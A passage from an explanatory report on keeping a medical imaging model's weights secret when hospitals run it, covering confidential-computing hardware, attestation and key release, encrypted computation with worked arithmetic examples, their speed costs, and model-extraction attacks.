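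The laboratory also has protections that few customers could match. Vox describes the laboratory's computers as a closed system with no connection to the wider internet. That makes it much harder for an intruder to reach the weights or for an employee to send them out, even if the system was built mainly to guard nuclear secrets. A hospital usually has to exchange records with other clinics, insurers and laboratories, so it can't cut its computers off from outside networks. OpenAI may well have been right to trust Los Alamos, but that doesn't show that the tumour company should trust a hospital.

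Phone apps are at the opposite extreme. A developer that builds a model into an app sends a copy to everyone who installs it, and little besides the licence terms discourages copying. The figures that Duy and colleagues cite imply that only about one in five such apps protected its model adequately. An app's user is a stranger to the developer, whereas a hospital is a known partner that the company can sue. But in both cases the model sits on a machine whose owner can examine it for as long as they like.

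The tumour company can at least write some precautions into the contract. RAND's *Securing the AI Lifecycle* recommends keeping weights on secure servers rather than local devices, encrypting them in storage and in transit, and restricting access by role. A hospital could do this by keeping the model on one locked-down server and giving radiologists a viewer that shows only the results. This would prevent radiologists from copying the weights onto a memory stick, but it wouldn't stop the administrator who runs the server.

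## The case for sending the model locked inside protected hardware

Even with a contract, the administrator of the hospital's server can read the weights. Chip makers, cloud companies and some model developers would rather protect the weights with hardware than rely on the administrator. The tumour company would send its encrypted model to the third hospital, which would run it on its own server, alongside its 6,000 scans. The server would decrypt the weights only inside a trusted execution environment, where the administrator could not read them.

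If this works, the scans stay in the building and nobody there can copy the model. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), by the security company Pattern Labs and Claude's developer, Anthropic, lists among the technology's uses putting a model on a customer's premises "without sharing the model with the customer". The tumour company could then sell to 300 hospitals it barely knows, because it would no longer rely on the honesty of their staff. It would instead rely on the chip makers, and on their chips resisting attacks by people who can open the case, which chips have sometimes failed to do.

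### Closing off part of the machine

Many servers use a program called a hypervisor to run several virtual machines, which behave like separate computers. The hypervisor can normally read the memory of every virtual machine it manages, and so can an administrator who controls the hypervisor.

Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP, two technologies built into server processors, remove that ability. The processor encrypts the memory of a protected virtual machine with a key that the hypervisor and the host's operating system never hold. It decrypts the weights and the scan only while the protected machine is working on them. If the hospital's administrator saves the contents of memory to a file, the file is unreadable. The hardware also detects attempts to corrupt the memory or restore old contents. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and colleagues, 2025) describes AMD's protection as similar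 to Intel's, with a similar effect on speed.

Intel also has an older technology, SGX, which isolates a single program rather than a whole virtual machine. Chrapek and colleagues found TDX much easier to work with because ordinary software runs in it unchanged. But TDX requires the model owner to trust the entire operating system inside the virtual machine, which gives an attacker more software to target.

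A protected virtual machine also doesn't stop someone who has a login inside it. Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues (2026) point out in *ENCLAVEX* that many clouds manage their virtual machines with a system called Kubernetes, whose administrator can open a command line inside a protected machine and act there with full rights. Their design gives decryption keys only to the application, after checking it, and disables the functions that would save its memory to a file. The tumour company would have to take similar precautions, because the hospital's administrator could otherwise log in to the protected machine.

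Graphics chips (GPUs) are separate devices, so on an ordinary server the host could read the weights as they travel from the main processor to the GPU. NVIDIA's H100, H200 and Blackwell chips have a confidential mode to prevent this. The two processors agree on a secret key and encrypt the data they exchange, and the GPU blocks the host's access to its memory. The GPU also turns off debugging and measuring tools that might reveal what it is calculating. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, add that Blackwell's confidential mode also encrypts the commands sent to the GPU and, when a model is spread over several GPUs, the traffic between them.

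An older GPU without such a mode can still be attached to a protected virtual machine, but the weights then cross the link unencrypted. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that this arrangement "is not airtight".

### Checking the machine before releasing the key

Isolation alone would not protect the model. The hospital could run its own program inside a protected virtual machine, ask the company for the key, and use it to copy the weights to a disk. So before releasing the key, the company asks for an attestation report on the running software, like those Cohere's customers receive.

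The evidence rests on a measurement, which is a hash of the software. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of characters, and changing one letter of the file gives a completely different string. The company can therefore calculate in advance what the measurement of its approved program should be. A key broker, a service that holds the key to the weights, then compares that value with what the hospital's hardware reports. The whole exchange runs as follows:

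1. The company encrypts the weights and sends the file to the hospital, which can keep it on an ordinary disk. The key stays with the broker.
2. The hospital starts the protected virtual machine, and the hardware measures the software as it loads.
3. The program inside asks the broker for a challenge, a random number that the broker will use only once.
4. The program creates a temporary pair of keys. Anyone can encrypt a message with the public key, but only the private key, which stays in protected memory, can decrypt it. The hardware signs a report containing the measurement, the challenge and the public key. If the model needs a GPU, the GPU signs a report as well.
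5. The broker checks that the signatures come from genuine chips whose certificates are still valid, that the challenge is the one it just issued, and that the measurement is on the approved list.
6. The broker encrypts the key to the weights with the program's public key and sends it. The program decrypts the weights in protected memory and is ready for its first scan.

Each check blocks a particular attack. If the broker ignored the signatures, the hospital could run a program that imitates a chip and reports any measurement the hospital chooses. If the broker didn't check whether the certificates had been revoked, a chip whose signing key had leaked would still pass. Without the measurement, the hospital could run its own copying program on genuine hardware. And without a report from the GPU, a properly protected virtual machine might send the weights to a GPU in its ordinary mode, where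 the host could read them.

The fresh challenge lets the broker tell a new report from one that the hospital recorded last year, perhaps on a machine that somebody has since broken into. The temporary key stops the hospital from collecting the key to the weights itself. The hospital can still get a genuine report from an uncompromised machine and pass it to the broker, but only that machine can read the broker's reply.

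Security also depends on where the broker runs. Pattern Labs and Anthropic consider an account with a cloud provider the most convenient place, because some providers' key services can already check attestation reports. But an intruder who takes over the company's administrator account there can rewrite the release policy and decrypt the weights without any protected hardware. Running the broker on the company's own machine avoids this, but building a secure key service and checking the reports correctly are both difficult. The broker can also run inside the trusted execution environment, so that the key never exists anywhere else. According to Pattern Labs and Anthropic, RAND's recommendations effectively require this for the models whose theft would be most dangerous.

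### When the approved program leaks

Attestation shows which program is running, but someone still has to establish that the program is safe. The Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure* states: "An attested application with an approved export function still has that function." Suppose the tumour company's engineers add a command that saves the weights to disk for quick restarts after a crash, and forget to remove it from the version they approve. The hardware will correctly report the approved measurement, the broker will release the key, and the hospital's administrator can then run the command and keep the file. The flaw that exposed requests at NEAR AI in November 2026 was also in code inside the protected area.

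Training makes the problem harder because the improved weights have to leave the hospital. If the company wants to train on all 10,000 scans without moving them, the program at each hospital needs an export function. The engineers can make it encrypt the weights so that only the company can read them, but a reviewer then has to check that nothing can leave the program any other way.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend keeping the program small, with as few outside components as possible. It should only load and run a model, so that the same program can serve many models and rarely needs changing. It should contain no secrets, because the program file is not encrypted and anyone can reverse-engineer it. The model's architecture, for example, should arrive encrypted along with the weights.

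They also want everyone concerned to be able to read the source code. The hospital has a strong interest in this because the program will handle its scans, although the code won't show what the encrypted model itself does. The finished program might still differ from the published code. One remedy is a reproducible build, in which the same source code always produces exactly the same program, so the company and the hospital can each build it and compare the results. This comparison matters because the build tools can be compromised. A talk at the Black Hat security conference in 2016 showed that some tools for building SGX programs were downloaded over an unencrypted connection, so an attacker on the network could have inserted malicious code.

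The weights need their own check because an approved program on genuine hardware can still load a tumour detector that somebody has altered to miss cancers. Microsoft's *How to secure edge AI in customer-owned environments* (2026) uses attestation to establish whether the machine and its software are trustworthy, and provenance (evidence of where a component came from and how it was made) to establish whether the model is. Microsoft would release nothing until both kinds of evidence are satisfactory, and it also expects evidence from the machine on which the model was built.

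### A file that carries the conditions

In September 2026 OPAQUE, a confidential computing company, published the Weight Custody Manifest, a draft standard for writing such conditions down. Imran Siddique, OPAQUE's chief platform officer, told Pogorelec (2026, *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*) that it "protects the model from the customer", whereas existing products mostly protect the customer.

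The manifest is a file that identifies a particular set of weights and lists the software measurements and hardware evidence that a machine must present to unlock them. It is signed by both the builder, here the tumour company, and the custodian, which operates the key broker. The broker also keeps its own record of which manifest it accepts, so that a hospital cannot write a more lenient one, sign it with its own keys and present it as genuine. A hospital that ran the broker on an ordinary server could probably read the key there, so a neutral university research centre might be a better custodian for the three hospitals.

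Siddique demonstrates the format with a short public example. The program creates a manifest and requests a key from the broker twice, first with an approved measurement and then with a changed one. The broker releases the key the first time and refuses the second, with the reason "measurement not in accepted_measurements". The demonstration uses invented attestation evidence, a placeholder key and no model, and it runs entirely as ordinary software on one computer.

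OPAQUE also published 91 test cases, covering the manifest's signatures, the release of keys, control of the model while it runs and the treatment of models derived from it. The reference software passes all 91, which shows that it applies its rules correctly, but the tests use invented certificates and leave out the cryptographic check of the GPU. The company would still have to test a particular hospital's server to find out whether it can keep the weights secret. OPAQUE says it has run the exchange on an NVIDIA H100 and on AMD and Intel servers in two commercial clouds. That is more relevant evidence, though it comes from the standard's own developer.

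### Permission that expires

A key released to the hospital in January may need to be withdrawn by June if the hospital has stopped paying or researchers have found a security flaw in the approved program. Microsoft therefore treats the release as a renewable lease that lapses when fresh evidence no longer matches the approved state. The Weight Custody Manifest similarly requires the protected program to renew its permission at set intervals. If the program fails to do so, it must stop answering and wipe its key. This would give the tumour company back much of the control it has when it hosts the model itself.

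Siddique also cautions that a program can mark a key as deleted while the key is still in the machine's memory, and that a lease needs a reliable source of time. A hospital that controlled the program's clock could make a one-month lease last for years.

Leases are a poor fit for the customers who most want a model on their own premises. A defence ministry or a bank may insist on an air-gapped machine, which has no connection to outside networks and so can't contact a broker every week. Microsoft accepts that disconnected sites cannot rely on live revocation, and advises them to check evidence locally and postpone risky operations when the hardware can't provide it. Google says it cannot remotely shut down the air-gapped version of its own system, according to DataCentreNews UK. That will appeal to a government worried about foreign suppliers, but it leaves Google with no quick way to withdraw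 the model from a customer that breaks the agreement.

### Gemini on machines Google does not own

That system is Google Distributed Cloud, which runs Google's software in customers' own data centres. Shirodkar (2025), in *Bringing Gemini and Google Agentspace to you on-premises*, announced that Google would offer its Gemini models there on NVIDIA's Blackwell chips. He was addressing organisations whose data can't leave the premises and which until then could use only openly available models. TechTarget's *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro extends on-prem GenAI support* called it the first proprietary frontier model available on customers' own premises; OpenAI and Anthropic had no such product at the time. The air-gapped version has since gone on general sale, and SC Media's *Google brings Gemini AI to on-premises data centers* lists three Singaporean government bodies and the Japanese telecoms company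 KDDI among the early users.

In April 2026 the cloud company Cirrascale (2026) announced that it would offer Gemini too. VentureBeat's *Google’s Gemini can now run on a single air-gapped server* (2026) describes the product as a Dell server with eight NVIDIA GPUs, installed in either Cirrascale's data centre or the customer's. Cirrascale's chief executive, Dave Driggers, said that the server holds the full model and belongs to either Cirrascale or the customer. According to Dell, the model and the customer's data stay encrypted from the server's memory to the GPU's.

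The weights exist only in memory that loses its contents when the power goes off, so a thief who unplugs the server gets no model. Driggers said that if anyone interferes with a machine's protection, it shuts down, records the violation and has to go back to Cirrascale, Dell or Google. New versions of Gemini arrive over a private connection. For customers that never allow a connection, Cirrascale wipes the old server and delivers another with the new version installed. Driggers did not explain how a disconnected server gets its model back after a power cut, which a hospital would want to know before relying on such a server.

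Google's willingness to send out its model in protected hardware is good evidence that a leading developer considers the protection adequate for at least some customers, but weaker evidence that it would hold against a customer determined to break it. The most confident statements about the server come from the man selling it, and banks and government agencies have reasons to behave well, as Los Alamos did.

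Confidential computing is extending to larger machines. In November 2026, Microsoft announced a technology preview of it on NVIDIA's Vera Rubin NVL72, which fills a whole rack, in *Confidential AI at rack scale*.

### What the protection costs in speed

Estimates of how much protected hardware slows a model down range from about 1 per cent to more than 60 per cent. Most measurements are of language models, which produce text one token at a time. For each token, the main processor sends the GPU a long series of commands, and the GPU does the arithmetic and returns a result.

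Confidential mode hardly affects the arithmetic, but it slows communication between the CPU and GPU because they have to encrypt everything they exchange. Asad and Grunseid, who work for Confidential.ai, measured this on a Blackwell B200. Sending one command took 3.45 microseconds normally and 15.7 in confidential mode. When they imitated a small language model that needed about 181 commands per step, each step took 2.6 milliseconds without protection and 6.4 with it. Recording the commands in advance and sending them to the GPU as a single package removed nearly all of this slowdown, with steps taking 2.5 milliseconds without protection and 2.6 with it.

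This also explains why larger models should slow down by a smaller percentage. Suppose encryption adds 2 milliseconds to every step. A step that takes a small model 4 milliseconds would then take 50 per cent longer, while one that takes a large model 40 milliseconds would take 5 per cent longer. Processing many requests together also reduces the percentage slowdown, because one set of commands serves all of them.

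The pattern doesn't always hold. Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, found a greater loss with a model of 30 billion weights than with one of 7 billion. They did not trace the cause. It may be that the larger model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, uses only about 3 billion of its weights for any one token, so it does less arithmetic per step than the smaller one. The two models also received requests at different rates.

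| Study | Hardware | Model and workload | Throughput lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chrapek and colleagues | One Intel processor, no GPU | Llama 2 with 7 billion weights, 1,024 tokens in and 128 out | 5–6% with SGX, 6–11% with TDX |
| Chrapek and colleagues | One H100 | Llama 2 with 7 billion weights, various batch and input sizes | 4–8% |
| Wang and colleagues | One H100 with TDX | Mistral-7B, 10 requests a second | 15% |
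| Wang and colleagues | One H100 with TDX | Qwen3-30B-A3B, 5 requests a second | 17% |
| Schambach and colleagues | One H200 with TDX | Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights, 1 to 64 requests at a time | 63%, falling to 35% |
| Asad and Grunseid | Four B200s with TDX | MiniMax-M2.7 with 229 billion weights, mostly generating text | About 1.5% |
| Asad and Grunseid | Eight B200s with TDX | Training models of 41 and 43 billion weights | 10–13% |

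Wang and colleagues report higher speed losses than the table does, at 17.7 and 21.1 per cent, because they divide the drop in speed by the slower, protected speed instead of the normal speed.

Much of the spread probably comes from software. On a single B200, Asad and Grunseid lost 35 to 39 per cent with the standard version of SGLang, a common program for running models, and under 1 per cent after packaging the commands and installing fixes. The studies used different models and settings, so they can't show how much of the improvement is due to the newer chip. They also don't test whether the protection works. Asad and Grunseid assume it does, and Wang and colleagues ran their tests without Secure Boot, which checks the software that starts the machine.

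The overhead from traffic between GPUs is harder to reduce, because the GPUs encrypt every byte of it and a bigger batch means more bytes. MiniMax-M2.7 lost about 3 per cent when Asad and Grunseid spread it over eight GPUs, twice as much as on four. Training has the highest overhead because the GPUs constantly have to share their results. Chrapek and colleagues found a similar effect without GPUs. When they split a model between two Intel processors, which encrypt the data they exchange, the loss under TDX rose to between 12 and 24 per cent.

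The tumour company can largely ignore these figures when it sells a detector. Asad and Grunseid measured about 10 gigabytes a second over the encrypted link to a GPU. At that speed, a 157-megabyte scan crosses in about 16 milliseconds, a delay a radiologist wouldn't notice. The weights take about 12 milliseconds and have to cross only once. The hospital might not need a GPU at all, since Chrapek and colleagues ran a model more than 200 times larger on a single Intel processor that cost $2,130.

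## The case for computing on encrypted models and data

A contract protects the tumour company only while everyone at the hospital honours it, and protected hardware works only while the chip resists attack. Cryptographers would rather rely on the mathematics of encryption. If the company and the hospital could calculate directly on encrypted numbers, neither the weights nor the scans would ever exist in plain form on a machine the other side controls. The hospital's administrator could open the case and copy the memory and every disk, but would get only ciphertext, the unreadable output of encryption. Reading it without the key would require solving a mathematical problem for which nobody knows a practical method.

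*CryptoGen* (Zhang, Javidnia and colleagues, 2026) presents computing on encrypted models and data as a way to avoid exposing either one. The two main methods are homomorphic encryption and secure multi-party computation, in which the parties compute a joint result without showing each other their inputs. Both are much slower than ordinary computing, and several existing systems protect only the customer's data, not the model.

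### Arithmetic on encrypted numbers

A toy version of homomorphic encryption needs only school arithmetic. Suppose the hospital wants to encrypt the brightness value 3. Its secret key is 1,234, and it keeps only the last four digits of every result. It multiplies 3 by 100 and adds a small random error, here 1, to get 301. It then picks a random number, 345, and multiplies it by the key to get 425,730, which it shortens to 5,730. Adding 301 gives 6,031, and the ciphertext is the pair (345, 6,031). To decrypt it, the hospital multiplies 345 by the key to get 5,730 again, subtracts that from 6,031, divides the remaining 301 by 100 and rounds to 3.

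The company can multiply the hidden 3 by its weight, 7, without knowing the key or seeing either the 3 or the answer. It multiplies both halves of the pair by 7 and keeps the last four digits of each, which gives (2,415, 2,217). To decrypt the result, the hospital multiplies 2,415 by its key, which gives 2,980,110. It subtracts the last four digits, 0110, from 2,217 to get 2,107, then divides by 100 and rounds to get 21.

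Meanwhile the error has grown from 1 to 7. If it reached 50, the rounding would give a wrong answer, so a program that runs dozens of layers has to refresh its ciphertexts along the way, an operation called bootstrapping. In *Cachemir*, Yu, Soto and colleagues (2026) ran a language model with eight billion weights on a GPU, and bootstrapping took more than half the time. They used CKKS, a scheme designed for approximate arithmetic on decimal numbers. Each of their ciphertexts holds 32,768 numbers, and one operation acts on all of them at once.

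Without the error, anyone who knew the contents of a few ciphertexts could find the key by solving a set of equations. The error makes each equation slightly wrong, and recovering the key from many such equations is called the learning with errors problem. An attacker could find a four-digit key by trying every possibility, but CKKS uses polynomials with tens of thousands of coefficients. Its security rests on a version of the problem called ring learning with errors. Sav, Pyrgelis and colleagues (2020) chose CKKS for *POSEIDON* partly because they expect it to withstand quantum computers too.

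Nobody has proved that the problem is hard. People believe it is because attempts to solve it have failed, so relying on the mathematics also requires some trust. If someone found a practical method, an attacker could read every ciphertext they had kept, including an encrypted weights file from a hospital's backup disk.

### Who holds the key

The model can stay with the company if the hospital holds the key. Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe Themis, an open-source system that does this for the language model Llama 3. The customer encrypts the input and sends it to the server, which computes on the encrypted input using unencrypted weights and returns an encrypted answer that only the customer can read. This would answer the hospitals' main objection to a hosted model. A thief who copied the traffic, as in the breaches that Dragos discovered, would get nothing readable, and nobody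 would have to trust a promise to delete the scans. The company could still count each hospital's scans, but it could no longer examine them for signs that someone was copying the model.

Fan and colleagues treat the weights as public and do not try to protect them. Yu and colleagues use the same basic arrangement but aim to keep the weights from the customer. In both systems, the weights are unencrypted on the server, so the company has to own that server or trust whoever runs it.

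The company could instead encrypt the weights with its own key and send them to the hospital. The hospital would multiply the encrypted 7 by its own 3, and the scan would never leave the building. A stolen copy of the file would be useless without the key. But the result would be an encrypted 21 that only the company could decrypt, so the hospital would need the company's help with every scan.

The hospital can keep the diagnosis private while getting that help. It adds a random number, say 50, to the encrypted 21 and sends the result to the company, which decrypts it and returns 71. The hospital then subtracts 50 to get 21. But the company can't tell what it has decrypted, so a dishonest hospital could instead add 50 to the encrypted weight, get back 57 and learn that the weight is 7. If each ciphertext held 32,768 weights and the company returned everything it decrypted, 916 requests would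 reveal all thirty million weights. To guard against this, the company would have to return only one number per request or demand proof that the ciphertext contained a diagnosis.

### Splitting every number in two

Secure multi-party computation often uses secret sharing. The hospital and the company split each number into two random-looking shares that add up to it, and each keeps one share. They calculate modulo 101, so results wrap round after 100. For example, 104 becomes 3 and −2 becomes 99. If the hospital's brightness value is 3, it can pick 60 at random, keep it and send the company 44, because 60 + 44 = 104, which wraps round to 3. The company splits its weight, 7, in the same way.

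To add two hidden numbers, each side adds its own shares. To multiply them, the two sides need shares of a Beaver triple, which is two random numbers and their product, prepared in advance. Here the triple is 5, 8 and 40, and neither side knows these numbers, only its own shares of them.

| Hidden number | Hospital's share | Company's share |
|---|---|---|
| Brightness, 3 | 60 | 44 |
| Weight, 7 | 90 | 18 |
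| First number of the triple, 5 | 30 | 76 |
| Second number of the triple, 8 | 50 | 59 |
| Their product, 40 | 99 | 42 |

Both sides now subtract their shares of 5 from their shares of the brightness, and their shares of 8 from their shares of the weight. The hospital announces its results, 30 and 40, and the company announces 69 and 60. Adding these up, both learn that the brightness minus the triple's first number is 99, or −2, and that the weight minus the second number is 100, or −1. If *x* is the brightness, *w* the weight, *a* and *b* the first two numbers of the triple, and *d* and *e* the two announced differences, then

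*xw* = (*a* + *d*)(*b* + *e*) = *ab* + *db* + *ea* + *de* = 40 − 16 − 5 + 2 = 21

Neither side can compute this whole sum, but each can compute its part from its own shares of *ab*, *b* and *a*. The hospital also adds *de*, which both sides know, and gets 99 − 100 − 30 + 2 = −29, which is 72 modulo 101. The company gets 42 − 118 − 76 = −152, which is 50 modulo 101. The two results add up to 122, which is 21 modulo 101.

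The company has seen its own shares, the hospital's 30 and 40, and the two differences. It knows that the brightness is two less than the triple's first number, but that number could be anything from 0 to 100, so the brightness could be too. The hospital knows just as little about the weight. More computing power wouldn't help either of them, because what each has seen fits every possible value of the other's number equally well.

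The company and the hospital must not reveal the 21 yet. If the company handed over its 50, the hospital could work out the 21 and divide it by 3 to get the weight. In a real model, the two sides therefore keep their shares of each result, use them in the next layer and reveal only the final answer. Even correct final answers can help someone copy a model.

*FuseFSS* (Ma, Li and Schmid, 2026) assumes that a dealer hands out the triple's random numbers beforehand. Other systems produce them with homomorphic encryption, which again relies on the assumption about learning with errors. The parties also have to use fresh random numbers each time. If they hid two brightness values with the same 5, the difference between the announced results would equal the difference between the values.

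Ma and colleagues have two servers compute on secret shares of a customer's data, and treat the model's weights as public unless someone chooses to secret-share them too. Their security proof assumes that the servers don't collude, since servers that pooled their shares could read everything. Collusion is less of a worry when the two parties are a hospital and a company, because each has its own secret to protect.

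### The steps that are not multiplication

Most models also contain steps such as ReLU, which replaces a negative number with zero and leaves a positive one unchanged. In arithmetic modulo 101, the numbers from 51 to 100 can stand for negatives. The hospital can't tell from its share of 60 whether the hidden number is negative. Adding the company's share of 44 gives 3, but if the company's share were 39, the result would be 99, which stands for −2. The company can't tell from its own share either, so they need a further protocol to compare the hidden number with zero.

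One such protocol uses a garbled circuit, in which one party encrypts a small logic circuit and the other evaluates it without learning the values inside. FuseFSS instead gives the two servers special keys that let each compute its share of a comparison. It runs 1.24 to 1.5 times faster than the best earlier system of its type.

Homomorphic encryption can only add and multiply, so it has to replace these steps with polynomials that give nearly the same results. A polynomial that stays accurate over a wide range of inputs needs more multiplications, which use up the ciphertext's capacity for further computation until it is refreshed.

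Das, Azad and Saxena (2026), in *A Graph-Based Analysis of Comparability, Scale, and Attribution in Private Transformer Inference*, observe that multiplying by the weights takes most of the time in an ordinary language model, whereas the non-linear steps take most of the time in an encrypted one. Many designers therefore use homomorphic encryption for the multiplications and secret sharing for the rest, as Zhang and colleagues do. In their introduction, Zhang and colleagues promise to protect the model as well as the customer's prompt, but their formal security goal covers only the prompt and the output.

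### Encrypted X-rays and encrypted training

In 2021, Kaissis, Ziller and colleagues applied secure multi-party computation to medical images. They built PriMIA, a free program for training and using medical imaging models, and tested it on a model that classifies children's chest X-rays. They trained the model by federated learning, adding noise to protect the patients and combining the updates securely. The model performed about as well as models trained locally without these protections. They then ran it remotely on encrypted X-rays, which hid the model from the image's owner and the image from the model's owner.

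This is close to what the tumour company wants when it sells a detector, and PriMIA is good evidence that the method works on real medical images with an expert-level model. It doesn't solve the company's problem during training, though, because the hospitals still receive a readable model. Combining updates securely only hides each hospital's contribution from the others.

Sav and colleagues' system, POSEIDON, keeps the model encrypted during training too. The participants create one public key together, and each holds part of the matching secret key, so they can decrypt something only if all of them take part. In each round, one participant sends the others the encrypted weights. Each of them calculates an encrypted gradient from those weights and its own unencrypted data. They add the gradients together, and the sender uses the sum to update the weights without decrypting them. The secrecy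 holds even if all but one of the participants pool what they know.

With POSEIDON, the company could send each hospital a hundred versions of its model without revealing any of them. But the experiments were small. Ten parties took 1.4 hours to train a simple network on 60,000 pictures of handwritten digits. Fifty parties took 175 hours to train a network with convolutional layers, which are common in image recognition, on 60,000 small colour photographs. Each photograph consists of 3,072 numbers, and a CT scan of 300 slices has 25,600 times as many. The training times are from 2020, and newer chips and software would shorten them, but training on 10,000 CT scans is a far larger task than any in these experiments.

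Splitting the key also changes who controls the model. If the company and the three hospitals each held a part, the company couldn't decrypt its own improved weights without all three hospitals. Some hospitals might consider that fair, since the weights contain what the model learned from their scans. The company might object, because any one hospital could prevent everyone from decrypting the weights by withholding or losing its part of the key.

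After training, POSEIDON's participants can use the model without decrypting it. According to *Secure Inference for Vertically Partitioned Data Using Multiparty Homomorphic Encryption* (2024), a user can download the encrypted model and run it on their own data. In Sav and colleagues' design, all the key holders must help refresh the ciphertexts and re-encrypt the answer for the user. A radiologist at the first hospital would therefore need the computers of the company and both other hospitals for every scan.

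### When one side cheats

All these protocols assume that each party follows the instructions and at most tries to learn something from the numbers it receives. Their security proofs don't cover a hospital that sends a false number. *Muse* (Lehmkuhl, Mishra and colleagues, 2021) showed that in many of the fastest protocols, a customer could recover the model's weights by sending false numbers.

The attack exploits the customer's control over its own shares. Suppose a value inside the model is −2. ReLU would turn it into 0, and the hospital could not learn how far below zero it had been. But the hospital can secretly add 10 to its share before the ReLU step, which makes the value 8. ReLU leaves 8 unchanged, and the hospital then subtracts the 10 to recover −2. Doing this at every layer removes the model's non-linear steps and leaves only multiplication and addition, so the hospital can choose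 suitable inputs and solve ordinary equations for the weights. The company sees nothing unusual, because a dishonest share looks as random as an honest one.

Lehmkuhl and colleagues' attack needed 22 to 312 times fewer queries than the best attack that used only a model's answers. Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov (2020), in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, used about three million queries to extract a 100,000-weight network from its answers. In the slides for their talk, Srinivasan, Lehmkuhl and colleagues add that the new attack recovers the weights exactly and works on networks 100 times deeper than the earlier attack could.

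A year later, *SEEK* (2022) described an attack on protocols that mix homomorphic encryption and secret sharing. The attack extracted ResNet-18, a common image-recognition model, with fewer than 50 queries per weight on average, even though the attacker saw only the category the model chose for each picture. At 50 queries per weight, extracting the tumour detector would take 1.5 billion queries. A hospital that treats 200 patients a week could hardly send that many unnoticed, so a limit on queries would stop this attack, though a later one might need far fewer.

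MUSE's remedy is to attach a code, which only the company can check, to each of the customer's shares. If the hospital adds 10 to a share, the code no longer matches. Before a garbled circuit runs, another protocol gives the hospital the data it needs to continue only if its share is valid. These checks make the stage after the customer submits an input 1.7 to 2.2 times slower than in a similar protocol that assumes honest behaviour. They add much more work to the preparation stage. *SIMC 2.0* (2022) puts MUSE's computation and communication at no less than 15 times those of Delphi, the protocol on which MUSE builds. Chandran, Gupta and colleagues have since designed a more efficient defence, *SIMC*.

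Themis isn't open to this attack because the customer does nothing between sending the input and receiving the answer, and so has no shares to alter. This is one advantage of using homomorphic encryption alone, despite the extra computation it requires.

The company could also cheat. Dong, Weng and colleagues, in *Fusion*, consider a server that secretly uses a low-quality model, which a hospital would have trouble noticing from encrypted answers. Chrapek and colleagues object that homomorphic encryption hides data but does not show that the server did the right calculation.

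### How slow it is now

Chrapek and colleagues also rejected homomorphic encryption for language models in 2025 because it can make calculations up to 10,000 times slower, a far greater slowdown than protected hardware causes. Encrypted systems have become much faster since then, but they were very slow to begin with.

*PUMA* (2023) reports in its title that secure inference with LLaMA-7B, a model with seven billion weights, takes five minutes. THOR, a homomorphic system from 2025, took about ten minutes to process one input with BERT-Base, which has only about 110 million weights. In *TurboFHE* (2026), You, Yang and colleagues cut that to 24.6 seconds on a single GPU. They also ran Llama-3-8B, which has eight billion weights, as Fan and colleagues and Yu and colleagues had done earlier that year.

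A language model first reads the whole question, then writes its answer one token at a time. The time for one stage cannot be used as the time for the other.

| Source | Model | Hardware | What the model did | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| THOR (2025, history), cited by You and colleagues | BERT-Base | One A100 | Processed one input | 602 seconds |
| You and colleagues | BERT-Base | One A100 | Processed one input | 24.6 seconds |
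| Fan and colleagues | Llama-3-8B | One H100 | Read 128 tokens | 366.4 seconds |
| You and colleagues | Llama-3-8B | One H100 | Read 128 tokens | 94.5 seconds |
| You and colleagues | Llama-3-8B | Eight RTX PRO 6000s | Read 128 tokens | 21.6 seconds |
| Yu and colleagues | Llama-3-8B | One A100 | Wrote one token | 97 seconds |

At 97 seconds a token, a 100-token answer would take about two hours and 40 minutes. Yu and colleagues calculated the 97-second figure by adding up the times for separate parts of the model, so a complete run might take longer.

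The times in the table count only calculation on the server, not time on the network. This makes little difference for a short text, because the customer sends the encrypted input once and then waits. In secret sharing, however, the parties exchange messages at every layer, and Das and colleagues note that such protocols can run well on a fast local network but slow down badly over long distances. A hospital working with a company in another country would therefore learn little from a speed measured between two machines in one room.

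Das and colleagues examined 62 encrypted systems and could directly compare the results of only one of the 1,891 possible pairs. The systems in the other pairs differed in what they protected, what they counted as part of the running time, or other conditions. The largest model any of the systems had run had 13 billion weights. For a model with 70 billion weights, Das and colleagues project minutes to hours of computing per token, plus terabytes of communication for setup.

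The tumour detector is a more promising case. It has fewer weights than BERT-Base and gives one answer per scan instead of generating tokens one after another. The larger difficulty is the size of the encrypted scan. With Yu and colleagues' settings, a CT scan of 300 slices would fill 2,400 ciphertexts of nearly 10 megabytes each. The 157-megabyte scan would grow to about 23 gigabytes and take half an hour to send at 100 megabits a second, before the company's server could start work on it. An X-ray of 512 by 512 points would need only eight ciphertexts and take about six seconds to send. A hospital that submitted its X-rays in the evening and read the results the next morning could probably accept several minutes of calculation for each one.

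## Whether a model's answers are enough to copy it

All four arrangements give somebody the model's answers, so even if the company keeps its weights secret, a customer could copy the model by collecting enough answers and working backwards from them.

How closely the customer can copy a model from its answers depends mostly on the kind of model. Three answers are enough to copy a very simple model exactly. The customer can usually only approximate a large network, but the approximation may be good enough to replace the original.

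### Solving for the weights

Suppose the company also sells a much simpler detector, which uses only two measurements of a lump: its diameter in centimetres, *x*<sub>1</sub>, and its brightness on a scale from 0 to 1, *x*<sub>2</sub>. It is a logistic model, which turns a weighted sum into a probability:

*p* = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−(*w*<sub>1</sub>*x*<sub>1</sub> + *w*<sub>2</sub>*x*<sub>2</sub> + β)</sup>)

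A hospital that wants to copy it has to find the two weights and the intercept, β. Taking the logarithm of the odds undoes the exponential and leaves an ordinary linear equation:

ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *w*<sub>1</sub>*x*<sub>1</sub> + *w*<sub>2</sub>*x*<sub>2</sub> + β

The hospital makes up three lumps and submits them.

| Diameter | Brightness | Probability returned | Log-odds | Solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
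| 0 | 0 | 0.0474 | −3 | β = −3 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.2689 | −1 | *w*<sub>1</sub> = −1 + 3 = 2 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.7311 | 1 | *w*<sub>2</sub> = 1 + 3 = 4 |

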